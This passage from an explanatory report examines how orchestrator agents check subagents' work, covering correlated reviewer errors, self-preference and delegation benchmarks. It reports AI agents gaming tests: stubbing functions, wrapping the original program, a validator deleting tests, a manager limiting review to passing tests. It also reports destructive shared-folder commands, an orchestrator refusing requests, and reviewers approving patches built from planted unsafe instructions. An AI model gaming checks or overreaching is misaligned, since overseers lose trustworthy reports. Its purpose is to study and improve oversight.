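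For a one-off request, the user can read the criteria before the work begins. A page of criteria takes far less time to read than the finished work, and an error found at this stage wastes no computation. In Reboot, 10 of the 29 human interventions clarified what the task required, for instance that success meant passing all the tests, not just most of them. Wang and colleagues note that better instructions could have prevented many of the interventions.

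### Passing the test without doing the job

A worker that repeatedly fails a test can fix the work or find another way to pass. When Sumner's agents had to get every part of Bun to compile, some replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which do nothing but still compile, so the compiler could not have caught them. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours.

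Reboot's agents did similar things. When one agent tried to translate all of pocketpy, the largest of the six programs, in one piece, it wrote a Rust program that just ran the original C program, and the other agents caught this. In the mujs project, a validator that was supposed to update the tests deleted 21 of them, and a person had to step in.

The orchestrator can also weaken the check. On a second attempt at pocketpy in one piece, the manager told the validator and the code reviewer to look only at tests that already passed. Every step ran in the required order, so the program that enforced the order found nothing wrong. Reboot then repeated the validation with a fresh manager, which did the same thing. The resulting program passed 50 of its 83 known tests. Wang and colleagues had assumed that the manager was reliable, but conclude that this assumption fails when the objective is too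 hard for the worker. They saw this behavior only in runs without the smaller stages.

These cases suggest keeping the tests, and the command that runs them, where neither the workers nor the orchestrator can change them. Ordinary software can run the complete set and check that the number of tests hasn't changed since the start. It can also hold some tests back until the end, as Wang and colleagues did for their evaluation, because a worker can't tailor its work to a test it has never seen. A held-back test stays useful only while its results are kept from the workers, since they could otherwise use those results to revise their work until it passes.

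### Work that has no test

For many tasks, nobody can write a program that recognizes a good result, such as a summary that describes a dispute fairly or a plan that suits a particular client. VeriMAP uses plain-language verification functions for such work, and they were its weakest part. Writing the criteria in advance didn't help much when a model still had to judge the answer. On MultiHopRAG, VeriMAP relied almost entirely on these functions, with about seven per task and hardly any Python checks, and the residual error rate was 22%, almost the same as with the generic verifier.

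An orchestrator can still test parts of such work. In a summary of a dispute, a program can confirm that each quotation appears in the document cited for it, that each party's filings appear at least once, and that the dates match the record. These checks don't show that the summary is fair, but they leave the reviewer with less to judge. Because a reader may mistake a long list of passed checks for approval of the whole summary, the orchestrator should report which conditions it tested and which it could not, so that the person who signs off knows nobody has yet judged its fairness.

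### Checking before a change that cannot be undone

VeriMAP's cycle of checking and retrying relies on failed attempts doing no lasting harm. This holds for calculations but not for payments, emails or file deletions. If a subagent refunds the wrong customer, even a check that catches every error will find the mistake only after the money has been sent. A false alarm can also do damage, because the orchestrator may tell the subagent to repeat a correct refund.

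The remedy is to separate preparing the change from making it. The subagent drafts a list of refunds but has no access to the payment system. A program checks each refund against the order, including the amount, the recipient and whether the customer has already had a refund. A second program carries out the list only after it passes, and exactly as it was checked. If anyone edits the list after the check, the check has to run again.

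Sumner's port nearly went wrong about two minutes after the agents started on all the files. One agent ran a command that set aside unsaved changes, another brought set-aside changes back, and then an agent ran a command that discards every change not yet committed to the project's history. The agents shared a working folder, so each could destroy the others' work, and no later test could have recovered it. Sumner told the agents to use only commands that save a specific file. For tests that could overload the machine, he found that instructions weren't enough and had the operating system limit memory and processing, though the machine still crashed several times.

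Reboot makes more changes reversible, so fewer need to be checked beforehand. Software outside the agents' reach saves a copy of the work after every step and keeps the logs. Each agent runs in a restricted environment. If a worker damages files, the manager can have it restore an earlier copy. If the whole working folder is lost, the system can return to the last good version.

Releasing software is only partly reversible, since developers can publish a correction but can't undo the crashes their users have had. Sumner merged the Rust code on May 14 but did not yet trust it enough for a general release, which came on August 20 as *Bun 1.4* (2026). In the meantime, a preview went to people who chose to install it. The team also ran 11 rounds of security review and fed Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, about 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to around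 15 proposed fixes. However, Claude Code began using the new version on June 17, as Willison confirmed in July by inspecting his own copy, so its users were running it two months before the general release.

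## When the checker shares the worker's blind spots

When no test can show whether work is correct, developers often have a second model review it. The review helps only if it finds faults the first model missed, and similar models may miss the same ones. This is likely in agent products, because the orchestrator, subagents and reviewers usually come from the same company and are often copies of the same model.

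### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the faulty results. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given fault with probability m². If the misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide, the probability is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The second term is the covariance of the two misses. It equals ρ times m(1 − m), where m(1 − m) is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability m.

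If each reviewer misses 40% of faults (m = 40%), two reviewers together catch 84% when their misses are independent, 72% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, and 60%, the same as one reviewer, when they miss the same faults. At ρ = 0.5, the second reviewer catches 60% of all faults but only 30% of the faults the first one missed.

These figures are for a system that rejects a result whenever either reviewer objects. This rule also raises the false alarm rate. The table shows the rule applied to the earlier example, where 15% of the work is faulty and each reviewer has a false alarm rate of 10%, assuming that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses.

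| Reviewers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Two, ρ = 0 | 84% | 19% | 3.4% |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 72% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| Two, ρ = 1 | 60% | 10% | 7.3% |

If an objection from either of two independent reviewers were enough to reject a result, they would wrongly reject about 16 of the 85 correct results, nearly twice as many as one reviewer would. Rejecting only when both object would avoid this, but the pair would then catch 36% of the faults.

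Similar arithmetic applies to the worker and its checker. Suppose the checker judges a result by working out its own answer, and each model gets 15% of tasks wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the checker also gets wrong 57.5% of the tasks the worker got wrong. Its 85% overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the tasks where a check is needed. The checker may still object if its own wrong answer differs from the worker's, so an error is most likely to get through when both make the same mistake.

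### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

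In the larger set, coming from the same company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they shared neither a company nor a basic design. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, weaker models scored too high because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the key.

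In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But when the questions were multiple-choice, Qwen2.5-7B got only 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

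Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even when they controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, they also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, including those from different developers. Both findings are correlations from models that are now well behind the best.

The pattern persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs that already had a trusted label. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At an 8% error rate, the formula predicts that two of them would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. That is 7.4 times as often, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues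 report.

Using different companies' models made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each pair, and the correlation among the leading models barely changed. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some pairs may be hard in ways that show up only in strong models' results.

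Models can also share errors because the instructions are unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of that kind. The paper's possible explanations include overly literal reading, conventions missing from the grading instructions, and disagreement among the human graders. If an orchestrator's brief leaves out a convention, changing the reviewer may not help, because every model may fill the gap in the same way.

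### Larger panels

A team could use more than two reviewers and take a majority vote. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The three leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' test were therefore worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 1.8 at the same correlation. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

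In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Voting as a panel, they were right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the panel did 2.5 and 6.5 points worse than its best member, though a team would need labeled examples to know in advance which member that was.

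When all nine judges in the first set agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Even so, an orchestrator shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as near-certain.

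Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent but still leave it less accurate than a few strong judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three-model panel.

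All of these studies used short questions. Reviewers of a long piece of work can also differ in which parts they check, so the correlations may not be the same.

### Self-preference

A model may also rate its own output too highly. This tendency, called self-preference, is a separate problem from shared errors. In the Django case described earlier, a reviewer that doesn't know Python treats 1 as equal to True would pass the faulty check no matter who wrote it. A reviewer with self-preference would be more lenient with its own faulty code than with equally faulty code from another model.

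According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), research in 2024 showed that GPT-4 could recognize its own text and linked this ability to self-preference. But a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it, and a simple test can mistake this for self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

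More recent tests still find this tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. The bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see which model had written each answer, and removing the grading criteria did not weaken it. But the outside judges' ranking isn't necessarily right. A judge may favor its own answer because it grades with the same medical knowledge, right or wrong, that it used to write the answer, so shared errors could explain part of this result.

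*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges graded code and medical answers against written criteria. The bias was stronger on outputs the judge recognized as its own. The GPT reviewers' leniency toward their own code in BOBA-Bench fits this pattern, but they could also have misunderstood the same requirement both when writing the code and when reviewing it.

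### Starting with a fresh context

Where the work appears in the conversation also affects how a model rates it. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate code patches and other actions, sometimes in the conversation that had produced them and sometimes in a new one. In one coding test, a model reviewing in a new conversation rated a working patch higher than a failing one 99% of the time. The rate fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

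In another test, the code contained planted instructions to do something unsafe. A model that had followed them was up to five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when reviewing it in the original conversation as in a new one. Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect, and letting it reason for longer did not consistently help. Starting a new conversation is therefore a better remedy than telling the model to be fair.

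The benefit is smaller when the reviewer has to find particular errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, and one review in the original session had 27.1%. That difference could be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song then looked at which errors the reviewers found. Two fresh reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings. A fresh review and a review in the original session shared 60%, so changing the context did not noticeably change which errors the model could find.

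An orchestrator already has some of this protection because the subagent did the work in a separate conversation. It loses the protection when it redoes part of the work itself or checks the final answer it has just assembled. At those points, using a new reviewer makes more sense than having the orchestrator check again. The reviewer should receive the user's request and the work, but not the reasoning behind it.

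### Using a different model family

A model from another company has different training, but it may also be stronger or weaker, so the effect of switching model families is hard to isolate. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests, along with how many programs the review fixed and how many it broke.

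| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failed programs, and Claude fixed 26 of them. On Claude's 10 failures, GPT-5.5 fixed no more than Claude did, and it broke 13 programs that had worked. This looks more like a difference in ability than a benefit of mixing model families. GPT-5.5's programs passed slightly less often after Claude's review than Claude's programs did without review, so a team could have done as well by having Claude write the programs.

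Song's follow-up study found a clearer benefit from combining models. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work, and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64. Of the 145 errors in files with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76. The gain could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from combining different models.

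The mixed pair's reviewers also tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation of 0.31 between their misses. The original model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. They both missed 43% of the errors, compared with the 36% expected from independent reviewers with the same catch rates. Song matched the findings to the planted errors automatically. The original model found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs, and the headline comparison used the best run.

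A reviewer from a different model family can raise false alarms of its own. Song attributed 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) changed the model family while keeping the model's size similar. Small open models checked 300 claims against fixed packets of evidence. Two instances proposed quotations that supported or refuted each claim. A third, the auditor, judged what each quotation showed without knowing whether its proposer had used it to support or refute the claim.

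Pavlíček and colleagues found that replacing a Qwen auditor with a Gemma model of similar size did not make the verdicts more independent. On claims that the Qwen model got wrong when judging alone, the verdicts were wrong in 32 of 59 cases with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. The researchers also measured how much the models' errors overlapped when each judged alone, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. The Qwen and Gemma models scored 0.78, while two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52.

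The larger Qwen and the Gemma model both tended not to give a verdict, while the smaller Qwen was more willing to. In one case, that willingness led three instances of the smaller Qwen to make the same mistake. They were checking the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and Pavlíček and colleagues had deliberately supplied only evidence about other claims. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. Two instances quoted it as refuting the claim, and the third, acting as auditor, agreed. A program had confirmed that the quotation was genuine, so the system declared the claim refuted. When the larger Qwen was the auditor, it judged the passage irrelevant.

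Reviewers from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Developers can test for this by giving the candidate reviewers the same work with known faults and counting how many faults each pair misses together. The pair with the lowest joint miss rate may not include the best single reviewer. Developers can also compare each pair's false alarms on correct work, since a reviewer that rejects at random will look independent.

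### Changing the evidence or the instructions

Two reviewers who read the same text can misread it in the same way, so some developers give the reviewer something other than the text to examine. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how the agent in Cursor, a code editor, changes a web page, opens it and examines a screenshot. Meiklejohn argues that this is a much stronger check than rereading the code, even though the same model does both.

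The argument is plausible, though Meiklejohn offers no measurements of how much it helps. A screenshot shows the result of running the code, so it can reveal that a button the model was supposed to add is missing. But if the model added the wrong button because it misread the user's request, it will probably approve the screenshot too. A test that the model didn't write could catch both mistakes.

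To check research against different evidence, an orchestrator could read the original documents instead of the subagent's notes. That would expose a misquotation but not an error in the documents themselves. If the subagent relied on a content-farm article, a second model that reads the same article may also accept its false claims.

Telling a reviewer to assume the work is faulty usually makes it stricter, but not necessarily better at telling good work from bad. Suppose the instruction makes the single reviewer in the example reject a random quarter of what it would have accepted. Its catch rate rises from 60% to 70%, but its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 32.5%, and the residual error rate stays at 7.3%. The unchecked list of possible gaps that Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 had a similar effect.

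A more specific instruction may help by directing attention to something the first reviewer didn't examine. For example, one reviewer can check who is allowed to change each record while another checks what happens when a connection fails. Both still have the same knowledge, but a fault that neither would notice in a general reading may be obvious to one that is looking for it. A team can also require a failing example or a quoted passage with each objection, so that the orchestrator can dismiss unsupported ones.

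### What same-model reviewers still catch

A model makes some mistakes only in some runs. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, for 8% of claims, whether the smaller Qwen model was right depended on the order of the evidence. Taking the majority answer from five readings raised its score from 186 to 196 out of 300. A second instance can catch such a mistake because it may not repeat it, but it is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding that recurs in almost every run.

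A developer writing on techtrenches.dev reports that a review subagent found a security flaw in chat application code that another instance of the same model had just written. Any user could write to anyone else's chat by changing an identifier in the request. The developer had two subagents review each change over several rounds until they found nothing more, one checking architecture and security and the other checking coding conventions. Across 17 pull requests, the agents and the developer made 32 corrections after the code was written, and by the developer's account none of those faults reached users.

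This is one person's experience, with no comparison group and no count of the faults that everyone missed. But the access fault was serious, and finding it took only an extra review by a model the developer already used. Xiang and colleagues' results also support this kind of review, since GPT-5.5 fixed far more of its own programs than it broke.

The same developer describes a fault that both reviewers defended. The application used one condition to hide the "copy", "like" and "dislike" buttons from people who weren't logged in. One reviewer called this correct because such users should only be able to read, and the other approved of how simple the code was. Neither questioned whether the buttons belonged under the same rule. But copying a message changes nothing on the server, so there was no reason to prevent it. The developer told the model to use separate conditions, which took two lines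 of code.

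## What evaluations of delegation measure

The reviewers in BOBA-Bench and similar studies judged one finished piece of work at a time. An orchestrator checks work in the middle of a larger job, while also writing briefs, waiting for reports and assembling an answer. Several evaluations now test models as orchestrators. They measure the team's final results, how the orchestrator assigns work, or both, but not how many of the subagents' errors the orchestrator catches.

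### What the evaluations hold fixed

To compare orchestrators fairly, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives them all the same pool of six small models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The orchestrator reads a description of each model and decides which ones to use. It may not use tools or answer the task itself, and the harness hides part of the task from it to minimize the effect of its own knowledge on the result. The benchmark has 400 samples, 50 for each of eight tasks.

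In *ClawArena-Team*, Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 12 orchestrators with an even more uniform team. One open model does all the work with text, images and video, and a smaller one handles audio. The orchestrator can read only text and open only some of the folders, so it has to delegate. The 41 scenarios, from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, contain 258 rounds of requests. Some of the files change before 44 of those rounds.

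*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents. Eight models each did the same 166 office tasks twice, once alone and once with the option of using subagents. The researchers also wrote an ideal delegation plan for each task, and for 77 tasks that plan is not to delegate.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an older study, tests 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement. In the "centralized" arrangement, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In the "independent" arrangement, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.

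| Evaluation | Held fixed | Scored |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Tasks, harness and pool of subagent models | Final results, time and cost, plus a model's ratings of how the orchestrator split, assigned and combined the work |
| Xiong and colleagues | Tasks, harness and subagent models | Requests completed, permissions granted and choice of specialist |
| Ding and colleagues | Tasks, harness and tools | Success, steps and cost compared with a single agent, plus the match with the ideal plan |
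| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Prompts, tools and computing budget | Task success, plus the extra work that coordination failures cause |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, includes an earlier multi-agent search test, which also measures the end result.

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which subagent results were faulty and what the orchestrator did with each one. None of these scores contains that information, though the logs behind some of them might.

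### What earns a high score

GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator in SwarmBench, averaging 50.5 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5 and the weakest model 25.2. Extra computation explained only part of the benefit of using a team. When Gao and colleagues let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising a long document until it had used as much computation as a team led by the same model, the agent's score rose from 26.2 to 31.3, while the team scored 40.5.

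One SwarmBench task comes close to measuring a catch rate. Subagents must download a set of files from a simulated website that also contains drafts, duplicates and outdated versions. A program then compares the final folder with a hidden list, matching files by their contents. A wrong file may be missing from the folder because no subagent downloaded it or because the orchestrator had a subagent remove it. The score is the same in both cases, but a researcher with a log of every download could tell them apart and count the wrong files that the orchestrator caught.

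SwarmBench's process ratings come closer to measuring how well an orchestrator checks its subagents' work. A language model reads the log of each run and gives the orchestrator separate scores from 0 to 100 for splitting the task, assigning the parts and combining the results. Orchestrators consistently scored lowest on combining. The rating model is instructed to mark down an orchestrator that trusts one subagent despite conflicting evidence, and to ignore whether the final answer is right.

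An orchestrator could score well on this rating by carefully weighing two conflicting reports, even if it then picks the false one. If only one subagent reports on a question and its report is false, there is no conflict for the judge to notice. The rating also covers other behavior, such as waiting for all the reports and merging them coherently, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor checking. Its correlation with a human annotator's scores was 0.73, so the two sets of scores share about half of their variation.

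ClawArena-Team uses no model as a judge. A program checks each answer, and the overall score is:

score = completion × (tool precision + read-only compliance + file precision + specialist accuracy) / 4

Completion is the share of requests that pass the program's check. Tool precision is the share of a subagent's granted tools that it used, and file precision is the share of its granted files that it opened. Read-only compliance falls when the orchestrator gives a tool that can change files to a subagent that should only read them. Specialist accuracy measures whether the image and audio specialists received images and audio. All of these lie between 0 and 1, so managing subagents well can't raise the score above the completion rate.

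| Orchestrator | Score | Completion | File precision | Tool precision | Specialist accuracy | Read-only compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.0% | 74.4% | 49.2% | 76.4% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% | 69.8% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.0% | 63.6% | 47.5% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.4% | 66.3% | 44.4% | 67.4% | 96.7% | 95.4% |

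GLM-5.2 completed more requests than GPT-5.5 but ranks below it, mainly because it gave subagents more tools that they didn't use. Fable 5's result partly reflects the work of Claude Opus 4.8, which took over on 124 occasions when Fable 5 refused a request. Each orchestrator ran the benchmark only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance.

These permission measures matter for safety because a misbehaving subagent can do less damage when it has access to fewer tools and files. But an orchestrator could score perfectly on all four while accepting every report without reading it. Checking the reports affects the score only through the completion rate.

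MS-Eval multiplies two quantities. One is the F1 score for how well the orchestrator's assignments match the ideal plan. The other is the average of three "utilities", for success, number of steps and cost. The utility for success is:

team's success rate / (team's success rate + single agent's success rate)

It equals 50% when the team does as well as the single agent. The other two utilities work the same way, except that fewer steps and lower costs are better.

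| Orchestrator | Delegated when the plan did not | Did not delegate when the plan did | Match with plan (F1) | Success utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 34.1% | 56.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 31.4% | 45.9% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, given the ideal plan | 1.3% | 2.2% | 92.5% | 49.6% | 39.1% |

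GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on nearly every task, and its success rate when it delegated was about a quarter lower than when it worked alone. Kimi K3 delegated less often, and its success rate was about 29% higher when it delegated. Kimi K3 ranks below GLM-5.3 because it left out many of the assignments in the ideal plans.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to checking. DeepSeek V4 Flash received the ideal plan and followed it almost exactly, but it succeeded about as often as it did alone, so assigning the right work to the right subagents was not enough. Poor checking may be one reason, but the subagents may also have done poor work, or DeepSeek may have used good work poorly. The scores don't show how much each contributed.

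### Signs of missed errors

Some of the failures in these evaluations clearly involve checking. ClawArena-Team places a plausible but wrong transcript beside some of its recordings. An orchestrator can read the transcript but can't hear the recording, so it should send the recording to the audio specialist. Some orchestrators relied on the transcript instead. In a smart-home scenario, one took a wrong humidity reading from a transcript that carried a warning flag.

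Other orchestrators kept using outdated information. In a product-launch scenario, an orchestrator acknowledged a correction in the conversation but never changed the document it had to deliver. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents that hold separate information, calls this kind of failure "detection without consequence". A fair test should not count it as a catch when an orchestrator notices a fault but leaves it in the final result. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a safety benchmark called TrustFork and found that when one subagent contradicted another's risky response, orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average.

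Ding and colleagues compared each team's run with a run by the same model working alone. In over half of the cases where the single agent succeeded and the team failed, they attribute the team's failure to "delegated failure propagation", in which a subagent's failure carries through to the final result. This is good evidence that orchestrators accept harmful errors. It doesn't show what share of errors orchestrators accept, because the count leaves out the errors they catch, so 30 accepted errors could be 30 out of 40 or 30 out of 300.

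The best-known classification of multi-agent failures, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), has the same gap. It sorts failures from more than 200 execution records into 14 types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 41.8% of the failures were specification problems (such as unclear roles), 36.9% were misalignment between agents, and 21.3% were task verification problems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines the verification category as insufficient or incorrect verification of intermediate or final results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger version of the collection, with 1,642 records from seven frameworks, labeled by a language model.

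The 21.3% is the share of observed failures that fell into this category, not the share of errors that checks miss. A better check might also have stopped many of the failures in the other categories. For example, if a subagent misreads its brief and the orchestrator accepts the result, a researcher could reasonably blame the misreading, the check or both.

### Why error amplification is not a catch rate

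Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams amplify them 4.4 times. They attribute the difference to orchestrators that intercept errors before the system combines the results. These two figures alone are not enough to work out the share of errors that orchestrators catch.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites them beside a simple model of how this would work. Suppose that each of n subagents makes an error with probability p, an orchestrator detects each error with probability d, and the job fails if any error survives. When errors are rare and independent, the job fails with probability of about np without an orchestrator and np(1 − d) with one. The second probability divided by the first is 1 − d. Since 4.4/17.2 is about 0.26, the orchestrator would seem to catch 74% of errors.

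The figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the probability of failure, so that conclusion would be wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated them from the tokens in the execution records. They also give a more direct measure, the team's error rate divided by a single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Even this ratio doesn't show the share of errors an orchestrator catches, because the orchestrator also splits the task and directs several rounds of work, which can prevent errors.

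### Why a final score cannot isolate checking

Several things besides checking raise a final score, most obviously strong subagents. If subagents get 5% of their results wrong and the orchestrator accepts everything, 95% of the final results are right. The share is the same if subagents get 20% wrong, the orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, and every repair succeeds.

Keeping the subagents fixed removes part of this problem, but an orchestrator can still get better work from the same pool. In SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of notes from earlier runs. Removing the notes on what each subagent model was good at lowered its scores by an average of 2.5 points, more than removing either of the other kinds. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a sloppier orchestrator might still succeed with a stronger pool.

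Splitting the work can also help without any checking. On financial analysis tasks, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a centralized team scored 63.1%. Independent agents, whose outputs nobody compared, scored about 55%, so roughly 20 of the 28 points gained were possible without an orchestrator that could reject work.

An orchestrator may also replace a faulty result by luck, when it redoes a part because a subagent ran out of time and never notices the fault. Some gains that appear to come from delegation don't involve it. Ding and colleagues counted 625 cases in which the setup with subagents did better than the single agent, but in 305 of them the main agent had not used any subagents.

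Some errors also turn out to be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' classification to its own agents' runs and looked for cases in which an agent approved a faulty output. This happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. A final score counts a successful run the same whether or not an agent approved a faulty output along the way.

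The earlier notation shows how much a final score combines. As before, p is the share of subagents' results that are faulty, c is the catch rate and a is the false alarm rate. Suppose that subagents redo everything the orchestrator rejects. Let s be the share of caught faults that this repairs, b the share of wrongly rejected results that it breaks, and h the share of escaped errors that do no harm. The final score is then:

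S = (1 − p)(1 − ab) + p[cs + (1 − c)h]

Even if a researcher knows p, many combinations of the other five quantities give the same score. For example, better repairs can make up for a lower catch rate.

In the hypothetical case below, two orchestrators receive the same 100 results, of which 20 are faulty, and no escaped error is harmless:

| | Orchestrator A | Orchestrator B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results rejected | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
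| Correct results rejected | 8 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Caught faults repaired | 10 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct results broken when redone | 2 of 8 | – |
| Final score | 88% | 88% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Residual error rate before repairs | 5.3% | 13.0% |

Both orchestrators deliver 12 wrong results, but A's are much easier to find. Eight of them are among the 24 results that A rejected and had redone, so a person who rechecks only those 24 can reduce the wrong results to 4. B rejected 8 results, and its subagents repaired them all. Its 12 wrong results are all among the 92 that it accepted the first time, and a reader can't tell from its log which ones they are.

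The two orchestrators also need different improvements, and neither developer can tell from the final score which one to make. A's developer should work on repairs, perhaps by sending the subagent a more specific description of the fault, while B's developer should work on the check.

### A test that would measure the catch rate

A better test would control which errors reach the orchestrator and record what it does with each one. It could work as follows:

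1. A fixed pool of subagents carries out a fixed set of briefs several times. The researchers save each work report, artifact and execution record.
2. An external check that the orchestrator never sees, such as a set of hidden tests or an answer key, labels each result as correct or faulty. The faulty ones are natural errors.
3. The researchers copy some of the correct results and put one known fault in each copy. These are seeded errors.
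4. They match every faulty result with a correct one for the same brief.
5. The orchestrator works on a complete job and receives one saved result for each brief. Every orchestrator under test receives the same results.
6. The harness records whether the orchestrator accepts each result, sends it back, redoes it or escalates it. If it sends a result back, a subagent from the same pool continues from the saved conversation.
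7. After the job, the external check grades the repairs and the final result.

Comparing an orchestrator's judgments of flawed work and matched correct work shows whether it can tell good results from bad ones or just flags certain kinds of task. Without that comparison, GPT-6 Astra's catch rate of about 60% in BOBA-Bench would have looked decent.

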